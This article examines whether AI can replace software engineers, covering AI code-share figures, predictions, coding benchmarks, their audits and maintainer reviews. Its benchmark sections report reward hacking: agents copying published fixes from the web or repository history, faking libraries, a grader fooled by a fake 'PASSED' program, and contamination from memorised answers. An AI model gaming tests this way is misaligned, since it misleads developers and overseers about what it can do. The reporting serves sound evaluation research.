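# Can AI replace software engineers? The arguments and the evidence on AI-written code

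## What would it mean for AI to replace software engineers?

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a computer program should do, building it, and keeping it correct and running while people use it. Engineers write most programs as source code, human-readable text in a language such as C or Java. A program called a compiler translates this into binary, the instructions that a machine executes. Since the early 2020s, large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and code, have quickly taken over a growing part of the writing. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this change among its own employees. At first they copied short snippets from a chatbot into their editors. From 2025 they used AI systems that edit whole files, and they now use systems that run code and hand hours of work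 to one another.

Whether AI can replace software engineers depends a good deal on what "replace" means. People use the word for several different claims and often cite evidence for one as if it settled another.

### One change, from request to repair

Suppose customers of an accounting program complain that its export button cuts off any file longer than 1,000 rows. Somebody has to find out why the limit exists and what the customers want. The limit may be a mistake, or an earlier engineer may have set it on purpose because large exports slowed the program for everyone else. The customers might prefer a file emailed to them each night. The team then has to choose a design. It can raise the limit, or it can prepare large files in the background, which means deciding where to store them and who may download them.

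Coding begins only at this point. The code is kept in a repository, which stores a project's code and the history of its changes. An engineer can edit it by hand or give the job to a coding agent, an AI model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges the task done. The agent's harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory of its earlier steps. The engineer or the agent then runs the test suite, code that runs the program and checks that it behaves as expected. A new test might export 5,000 rows and check only the number of rows in the file, so it would pass even if the file contained another customer's invoices.

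The finished change is submitted as a pull request, a proposal that others can review. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads it and asks for corrections, rejects it or merges it into the main code. The team releases the new version to production, the live system that customers use, and watches for errors and rising costs. If exports fail at the end of the month, when accountants need them, somebody has to notice, restore the old version and find the cause. Two years later, an engineer who has never seen the export code has to update it because the tax rules have changed.

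Agents already work at many of these points. Google Cloud, for example, uses them to secure its own software. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud uses AI agents to secure software lifecycle*, lists design review, code scanning, fuzz testing (feeding a program malformed or random input to see whether it breaks), writing fixes, and checking live systems. IT Brief UK reported that fixes still go to a human reviewer, but only after they pass validation.

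### What makes code good

Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. That is a fair start, but comparing AI-written code with human-written code requires finer distinctions, because each condition covers several ways code can fail. Good code is correct, which means it does what the request called for, including in cases that no test covers. It is secure, so that an attacker cannot use an export button to read other people's accounts. It is readable. It is also easy to change, which is a separate property because even a clear function may have copies in nine other places that need the same change. Lastly, it fits its project. If an agent writes its own date formatter when the project already has one, the code works, but the team then has two formatters to update.

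Engineers call the extra work that such shortcuts cause later technical debt. Maintainability is how easily people or agents can understand and change the code later. Mergeable code is code that a project's maintainers would accept, which requires more than passing the tests. A test suite measures correctness fairly well and security a little. The other properties are much harder to quantify because assessing them takes a reader's judgement or time.

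### Four claims behind one word

When someone announces that AI is replacing software engineers, the claim may be any of these:

1. AI writes most of the code.
2. AI completes whole tasks without human help.
3. A team that uses AI needs fewer engineers for the same output.
4. Software gets built and stays in working order with no engineer at all.

AI can write nearly all the code while a person makes every decision about it. Boris Cherny was still running Anthropic's Claude Code product in January 2026 when he said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months, as Nolan reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026).

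The claim that AI can complete a whole task is stronger, and how strong depends on the task. Anthropic distinguishes the work it gives people by their experience. A beginner is told to fix a broken export button, a more experienced engineer has to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. If an agent can fix the button without help, that is very little evidence that it can decide what the team should build.

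Even if an agent can finish coding tasks alone, a team may need about as many engineers as before, because coding takes up only part of their week. As a hypothetical example, if an engineer spends 30% of her time writing code and AI makes that part eight times faster, her old week's work takes 0.70 + 0.30/8, or about 0.74, of a week, so she is 1.36 times as fast overall. If writing code took no time at all, she would still be only 1.43 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has run into this limit, with human review becoming a new bottleneck as more code moved through the company.

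Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and used the differences in timing to estimate the tools' effect. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry over to software output or employment. With agents in particular, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Even if a firm needs fewer engineers for a given product, it may not employ fewer overall, because cheaper software may lead it to make more.

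The claim that no engineer is needed covers every stage of the export button's life, including deciding what customers want and repairing the button two years later. If one engineer were in charge of fifty agents, an enormous number of jobs would be lost, but the claim would still be false because that engineer would be needed.

### What "AI writes 75% of our code" counts

Companies mostly publish figures on how much of their code AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *Cloud Next '26* (2026) that AI now generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. The share was 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic put its share above 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

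A percentage of this kind can measure at least three things. It may be the share of lines written by AI, in which case a long file of routine settings counts for more than a one-line fix that took two days to find. It may be the share of commits, the sets of changes that engineers save to a repository, and then the figure depends on how much AI help a commit must include to be counted. Or it may count the suggestions that engineers accept from a code-completion tool, even if they rewrite them a minute later. Google did not say which measure it uses.

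Anthropic's figure for AI-written code is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code that never reach production. Anthropic calls the lower figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated files that no human typed either. An earlier estimate shows how much the choice of what to count matters. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research in autumn 2025, estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of merged lines, but closer to 90% of all code that was "at all useful", including one-off scripts.

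None of these measures gives the share of engineers' work that AI does. Counting lines can overstate that share, because deciding, reviewing and watching the live system produce few lines or none. It can also understate AI's contribution. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours. That work would normally have taken two to three days, but it would hardly affect a count of lines.

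AI also writes code that nobody would otherwise have written. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. Anthropic lists it among the work that would not have happened without AI, so it raised the share of code written by AI without taking a task away from anyone.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. The 80% share is therefore consistent with engineers typing more code than they used to. They surely type less, given those automatically generated files and the employees who describe going months without writing a line, but the 80% figure alone doesn't show this. State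 of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a widely shared post that mistook the share of code for a share of people.

The shares are still a rough sign of change. Redwood Research thinks merged lines have some predictive value, though it guessed in 2025 that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reached a higher estimate from the eightfold rise in merged code. Assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before, he found a gain of more than twofold in a researcher's total output in every model he tried, though he says colleagues at METR disagree with him. Anthropic itself calls eightfold "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Six months after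 Pichai gave the 75% figure, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, with some components automated and people still involved. AI research is only part of Google's engineering, but one would expect an early effect there.

### Predictions and their dates

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be "writing essentially all of the code". He added that the programmer would still have to specify the overall application and its design. In September 2025, when the first deadline fell, Amodei remarked that people thought the prediction false because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. That was a fair complaint, since he had predicted who would write the code, not how many engineers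 would lose their jobs. But Redwood Research judged that the prediction had failed, because about seven months after he made it, only a minority of teams even inside Anthropic had AI writing 90% of their code. Fourteen months after the prediction, Anthropic reported a figure of more than 80%, so the prediction came roughly true there, many months late. No one has measured the share for the industry as a whole. The closest figure comes from a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools. Its respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

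In February 2026, Elon Musk predicted that AI might soon make source code unnecessary. He told staff of his AI company xAI that "maybe even by the end of this year" people would not bother with coding, because AI would create the binary directly. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dates the meeting to 11 February, and Babu and Hu reported the remark for Reuters at the time. When it circulated again as news in June, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk* (2026) placed it at "a recent conference" and dropped the "maybe" from its headline, while Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026) correctly traced it to the xAI meeting. Musk did not say who would decide what the binary should do, and without source code a reviewer would have nothing readable to review. engrlog, in *Why "Skip the Code, Ship the Binary" Is a Category Error*, objects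 that this would undo what the first compilers achieved in the 1950s, when automatic translation cut a month of manual coding to five minutes. In late November, with a few weeks of the year left, agents were still producing large amounts of source code, and Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, complains of "sprawling, hideous amalgamations of code".

Christian Klein, chief executive of SAP, Europe's largest software company, has come closest to predicting a company without engineers. He told the *Australian Financial Review* in June 2026 that there was a chance of "no one developing software inside SAP any more" in three to four years, or by 2029 or 2030. He was describing a possibility at one firm, and according to Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026), he expects SAP to need more data scientists, and product managers who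 understand businesses and can "vibe code", that is, make software by describing it in plain language. SAP would then have no one with the title of software developer, but people in other jobs would do some of the work in the export-button story. Anthropic predicted more firmly, also in June, that humans will stop writing code once AI-written code is as good as human-written code, which many of its staff think is roughly the case already. It expects humans to continue reviewing code.

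Sceptics mainly reply that writing code has only ever been part of the job. Paxton argues that decisions about what to build and how it fits together become more valuable as writing code takes less work. O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* notes that the occupation continued each time an earlier way of programming ended, as programmers moved from wiring circuits to flipping switches, then to assembly language and Fortran.

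## What do coding benchmark scores show?

Most of the evidence that AI can complete whole tasks without human help comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks graded in a standard way. Coding solutions are usually graded with a test suite, and the score is then the pass rate, or the share of tasks on which a solution passes. AI companies routinely report these scores when they release a model.

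### How tests grade a solution

Many coding benchmarks follow the pattern of SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects, 850 of them from Django, a toolkit for building websites (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Each task starts from an issue that someone reported on GitHub, the site where these projects keep their repositories, and that an engineer already fixed in a pull request that also added tests. In one Django issue, the login code queried the database even when there was no username. The engineer added two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing.

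The model gets the repository's code from before the fix and the text of the issue, and has to write a change without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and must still pass, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. A solution counts only if it passes every test in both sets.

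Grading AI solutions with the original engineer's tests is cheap, treats all models alike, and uses real problems. But the engineer wrote those tests to check her own fix, and the benchmark applies them to solutions she never thought of. Her fix has also been on the public internet for years. Nearly all the flaws found in these benchmarks come from one of these two facts.

### From HumanEval to Terminal-Bench

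The earlier standard was HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021. It had 164 handwritten problems, each requiring a single function. SWE-bench tasks used a whole repository instead, but some were unfair or impossible. In August 2024 OpenAI therefore released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had selected from 1,699. Three engineers checked each task independently.

The best models were soon solving most of those as well. In September 2025 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, released a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Its public part has 731 tasks, and the average reference solution is 107 lines across about four files, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Scale chose projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, and it kept a separate set of 276 tasks from startups' private code. At launch OpenAI's GPT-5 came first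 with 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 had 23.1%, while top models were passing more than 70% of Verified, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*.

Terminal-Bench, led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute, covers a wider range of work. An agent gets a command line and a goal, such as configuring a server, processing data or training a model. According to Snorkel AI, a data company, the first version had 80 tasks in May 2025 and the second had 89 that November. By 1 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 87.6% on version 2.1, a correction of the second, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026).

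A benchmark score depends largely on which tasks the builders choose, so 87.6% is not the share of terminal work that AI can do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 83.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 33.8% of version 3.0, for which the team collected 74 harder tasks. For version 4.0, the team dropped eight tasks, two of them because every current model always solved them, corrected 19 others and gave agents eight hours for each task. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, first with 67.2%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Benchmark builders want tasks that the best models sometimes fail, because only those distinguish one model from another. Differences between models on the same version are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

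Even those differences depend on the harness. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported 88.0% for its GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Anthropic got about 81% for the same model in another harness. That seven-point difference is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing faulty tasks. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, which would be 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 tasks were all sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had put the error rate at 5–10%.

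One faulty task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests start. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one bug, but its tests cover three because the original pull request fixed three.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. In July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Those 286 were then reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to the repository ran the tests and studied where models had failed, repeating this several times before a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline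 classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers examined every flagged task, forming a view before they saw the pipeline's analysis, and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so both counts could be low.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. The examples below come from the pylint task, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired edition that Scale AI and Reflection AI produced in October.

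| Fault | Example | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests need a function with one particular name | Correct solutions fail |
| Underspecified instructions | A scanner must report an app as "Sample", but nothing tells the model to remove ".app" | Correct solutions fail |
| Tests with low coverage | The tests of a new cache check only its error paths, so a cache that stores nothing passes | Incomplete solutions pass |
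| Misleading instructions | The description calls for one space and the test for two | Models that follow the instructions fail |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation, this time without naming a replacement. It had something to gain from discrediting the benchmark, because a rival held the top score. Wombatech, a site that compares published scores, attributes that score of 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own harness. But Scale AI had an interest in defending its benchmark, and its repair still affected far more tasks than OpenAI had called broken. Dan and colleagues corrected 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. About half of those 480 tasks had problems with the grading scripts or the test environment, which OpenAI's four kinds of problem hardly cover.

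### How a model can pass a broken task

A pass rate of 80.3% on 731 tasks is 587 passes. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound, so even a model that solved every sound task would need 75 passes on broken ones to reach 587. That minimum is 56 by the pipeline's count of 200 broken tasks and 105 by the engineers' count of 249. If 30% are broken and the model solved 90% of the sound tasks, which would be very good, 126 of its passes were on broken tasks, more than half of all the broken tasks.

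Weak tests explain some of this, because low coverage makes a task easier than it should be. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies of the original SWE-bench and of Verified. In one, 12.75% of 251 solutions from a GPT-4 agent passed despite being wrong. In the other, 7.8% of passing solutions were wrong. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), this happens either because the tests never run the code the model changed or because they run it but check only something superficial about the result.

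Weak tests can't account for all 75, though. OpenAI's engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks. By their count, the model passed at least 105 broken tasks, so at least 36 of those had some other main fault. In most tasks with another main fault, the tests demand something that the instructions omit or contradict, so the model must have got the missing detail from somewhere else.

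A model may pass a test that requires an unstated function name by guessing the name. After reading much of the surrounding project, it can often predict what the engineers would call a function, and the resulting code may be perfectly good. The other possibility is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's tasks or answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI noticed contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 Verified tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly call for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2".

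To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns about each Verified task. Given part of the description of the Django login issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line fix exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from another fix word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task's description and solution, including the line numbers. OpenAI also found contamination on SWE-bench Pro, but much less, and no model reproduced a complete fix there.

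### Looking up the answer

Agents can also find the answers during the test. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the score is meant to measure. In an audit for Cursor, which makes a coding tool, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent found the accepted pull request or the repaired file on the public web and copied it almost verbatim. In another 9%, it searched the repository's stored history, which still contained the later commit with the fix. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

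Jain then removed the history, blocked internet access except to a list of approved package sites, and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The result is easier to trust because Cursor published the larger drop for its own product. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a percentage point, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newer Claude models.

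Opus 4.8 could solve roughly three quarters of the tasks it had looked up fixes for without retrieving them. Retrieved fixes made up 63% of its passes, or about 55 of its 87 points, but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points. Dan and colleagues saw much the same with a model that had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. It still passed 237 of them after they blocked the site. Some of these passes may be fixes that the models had memorised in training.

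Other exploits target the grading. The original harness ran the tests on the same virtual machine the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues wrote a script that changed no source code but replaced the Python program with one that prints "PASSED", and it received full marks. Real agents used subtler methods. When the researchers cut off network access, some agents that could not download a software library made a fake one outside the change they submitted, and their solutions passed until the researchers graded them on a clean machine.

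Developers can mislead themselves in this way too. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how a model in training at the AI company Poolside rose 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, enough to top the leaderboard. The model had learned to mine the leftover history. After Poolside's team fixed that, they found further exploits.

In mid-June 2026 Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents because models could copy the answers. It substituted DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 tasks are new, have no published solution and run without internet access. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The Terminal-Bench team wants agents to have internet access, as they would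 at work, but now gives zero to any attempt that finds its solution online, according to its *Leaderboard integrity update*.

### How much the instructions already decide

Even a benchmark with no broken tasks or leaks may leave the agent little to work out for itself. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a faster way to do one of the slower jobs in NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The job is to decide whether two networks have the same structure, ignoring the names of their points. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reprints part of the instructions, which name the replacement `fast_networkx`, give the exact line that has to import it, and list what the agent can leave out, including drawing and every other algorithm. They even cover the case in which Python treats the number 1 and the value True as equal.

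The instructions also explain how the code is graded. A hidden program first compares the code's results with those of NetworkX 3.4.2 on a list of cases that includes empty networks and points without connections. It then times the code on pairs of random 300-point networks with five connections per point. The average speed-up must be at least 5,000-fold.

The programming is hard, and an agent that manages it shows real skill. But the agent had very little to decide, unlike the team that had to sort out the export button. Cognition, which sells a coding agent and has its own benchmark to promote, argues that most benchmarks set tasks like this one and that models have become very good at them.

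Repairing a benchmark tends to make the problem worse. Dan and colleagues sensibly required the instructions to state every behaviour that the hidden tests check. This rule stops correct solutions from failing for no good reason, but it also means that a request as vague as the one about the export button could never become a fair task. To assess the qualities that tests miss, METR and Cognition have relied on maintainers' judgement.

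### What is left of the gain

SWE-bench Pro's top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but part of the rise had little to do with better models. GPT-5 scored the 23.3%, and Scale Labs now lists the same model at 41.8%, a gain equal to about a third of the 57-point rise. Scale used to cap the cost of some runs and stop them after 50 turns, and now it allows 250 turns with no cost cap. This change probably explains most of GPT-5's gain.

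Fable 5's score of 80.3% may include answers that the agent looked up. Nobody has published a sealed run for the model. If sealing lowered its score by 14 points, as it did for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 would have scored about 66%, and the gain over GPT-5 would be about 24 points. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different harnesses and assumes that Fable 5 would lose as many points as Opus 4.8 did.

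The broken tasks, by contrast, tend to lower scores, because most of their faults make correct solutions fail. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, had an AI judge check attempts at 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Datacurve concluded that the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Datacurve was promoting a competing benchmark, but Scale's repair also suggested that faulty tasks had lowered scores. Of 18 tasks that every system had failed before Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions, all the leading systems now solve 15.

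On the repaired benchmark, with the network closed and each solution graded on a clean machine, Claude Opus 5 passed 638 of 642 tasks, or 99.4%. The weakest of the eleven systems, Claude Haiku 5.5, passed 87.2%. On the 51 hardest tasks, Opus 5 passed 50 and Haiku 5.5 passed about half. The gain was certainly large, and looking up answers does not explain it, but its exact size is unknown because these models are newer than Fable 5 and nobody has run GPT-5 on the repaired set.

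Memorisation is still possible, since the original fixes are older than the models. The best check is to test models on code that was never public, where there is no published fix to remember or find. On Scale's private set, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 17.8% of the tasks in 2025, and by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 passed 47.1%, though looser limits may also account for some of the increase.

So agents have quickly become much better at making precisely described changes in projects that already have tests. It is less clear how far this improvement carries over to companies' own code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on private code licensed from businesses, with tasks such as getting bills right, calculating taxes and migrating customers, where an agent has to work out each firm's own rules. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, compared with 99.1% on the repaired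 SWE-bench Pro in the same harness. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so a few easier ones would change the score a good deal, though hardly enough to close the 60-point gap.

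## Would project maintainers accept the code that AI writes?

A pull request that passes every test still needs a maintainer's approval, and two organisations have tried to measure how often AI-written code would get it. METR gave AI solutions to maintainers and recorded their decisions. Cognition had maintainers write out their standards, so that it could grade any number of models without consulting the maintainers again.

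### METR's blind review

The first attempt to test this, METR's *Research Update* (2025), was small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the original engineers' tests 38% of the time. METR researchers read 15 of its pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three also lacked adequate documentation.

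One of the 18 tasks called for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's code includes a special case for an empty text, which runs only when a count is zero. The code calculates that count by adding one to a number that is never negative, so the special case can never run. The function still returns the right answer for an empty text, so no test of its results would reveal the dead lines. An engineer changing the function later would first have to work out that they do nothing.

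In March 2026 METR published a much larger study, for which it recruited four maintainers by cold email. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation builder Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). METR put each solution into a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue arose. It asked the maintainers to accept the solution or request changes, as they would in real life, and to give their main reason.

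METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch (a set of changes to the code). It acknowledges that they may sometimes have guessed, since AI code has recognisable patterns. The review also differed from a real one. The projects' automatic checks could not run on the old copies of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to ignore whether a pull request included proper tests, which helped the AI because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done so badly on that point.

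### Adjusting for the maintainers' own strictness

To find out how strict its reviewers were, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 32 of them (68%). Taste probably explains a good part of the rejections, because the maintainers rated the average human patch about 90% of the way to being mergeable.

METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%, so they accept the model's solutions half as often as the human code that the projects merged. The test-based scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes its own tests.

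On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points above their adjusted acceptance rates and 34.9 points above their raw ones. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and got a maintainer's approval on about 23%. So the maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with seven in ten of the human patches. METR reports that maintainers would not merge about half of the passing AI patches even after the adjustment.

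The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Across that range, a raw 34% would become anything from 42% to 62%, and the average gap would still be about 16 to 30 points. METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68%.

A second weakness is that METR counted every solution that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject, although OpenAI's audit had shown that some of Verified's tests fail correct solutions. METR checked this by showing maintainers 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, though it had not picked the patches at random. The maintainers found that the tests had wrongly rejected a solution in only one task. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of four in ten with seven in ten, which includes only patches that passed.

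The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their gaps could reflect either the project's standards or the reviewer's. METR also found that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it calls this weak evidence, and the trend was reversed in scikit-learn.

### Why maintainers turned the patches down

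Maintainers mainly rejected patches that were poorly written or ignored the project's standards, broke other code, or did not solve the problem in the issue. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors, so fussiness about style does not explain the whole gap. Weak tests had let the faulty patches through.

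The mix of problems in the patches changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests and still did not work. Claude 4 Opus gained few acceptances over 3.7 Sonnet, but it solved many tasks that 3.7 Sonnet had failed outright, with poor code quality as the only fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

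Another benchmark, Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench, shows a similar split between the two companies' later models. It reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which also counts design preferences and a judge's score for taste. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate of four models, 56.8%, but the lowest tasteful rate, 15.9%. Claude Fable 5's rates were 46.5% and 29.1%. The judge may simply prefer one company's style, though METR's human maintainers, who did not know which model they were reading, had leaned the same way.

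METR also converted its results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by maintainers. These figures are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks and METR had to extrapolate, but METR considers the large difference between them sound.

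Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, does not think such a difference will matter for long. According to The Decoder, he believes AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall soon disappears. At that pace, going from 8 minutes to 50 takes about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months. A model released between spring 2026 and early 2027 would then do as well with maintainers as Sonnet 4.5 did on the tests in September 2025. That model would also score higher on the tests than Sonnet 4.5 did, so anyone who looked only at its test score would still overrate it.

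METR cautions that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human patches were finished work, most of them revised after rounds of reviewer comments. The changes were small, and the human versions averaged about 17 lines. METR used a single harness and no model later than Sonnet 4.5, and it expects that better instructions would remove many of the quality problems. The study is good evidence that passing tests was very different from satisfying a maintainer in 2024 and 2025. The main evidence on 2026 models comes from Cognition.

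### How FrontierCode grades a change

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the 150 tasks in FrontierCode, released in June 2026, for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's. The agent also gets the project's general rules on testing and formatting, and has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

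Each task has a rubric, a weighted list of criteria by which Cognition grades the solution. The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, which a solution must meet to be merged. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. One that meets them all passes, and its score is the weighted share of the whole rubric that it meets. Suppose a rubric gives 60 points for correct behaviour, 20 for staying within scope and 20 for readability, and the first two are blockers. A correct patch that stays within scope but is hard to read scores 80%, while a correct and readable patch that also rewrites an unrelated file scores zero.

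Some of the checks are ordinary tests and commands. Others cover things that most benchmarks ignore. For example, the scope check limits which files and how many lines a patch may change, and sometimes an AI model also judges whether the changes stay inside a particular function.

Cognition also checks the tests that the agent writes by running them on the unrepaired code, where they must fail. If an agent removed the 1,000-row limit from the export button and added a test that exports 500 rows, that test would pass before and after the repair, so it would never reveal that the limit had come back. A test that exports 5,000 rows would fail on the old code and satisfy the check, even if it only counted the rows, because the check only shows that a test can detect the original fault. If the task is to add a new function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code, however little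 it examines, because the function isn't there yet.

Lu and colleagues also tried to avoid the problem with the pylint task, where the tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned. An AI model adjusts the tests, or occasionally the program, to match the names and error messages the agent chose, and Cognition then runs the tests. This is fair to unusual solutions as long as the model doesn't change anything substantive.

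A second AI model scores the patch's style and readability against a rubric that the maintainer wrote, and the score must reach a set threshold. To catch flawed rubrics, each task's author tried to get a good score with a lazy or incomplete solution. The author then wrote a valid solution that was very different from the reference one, to see whether the rubric wrongly rejected it.

### The LOG_WARNING task

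One published task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project whose code prints warnings in many places. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and sends it to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. The agent then has to use this function for every warning in the project.

Some of the warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified version:

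```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This file is very large.\n"
              << "Loading it may take a while.\n";
```

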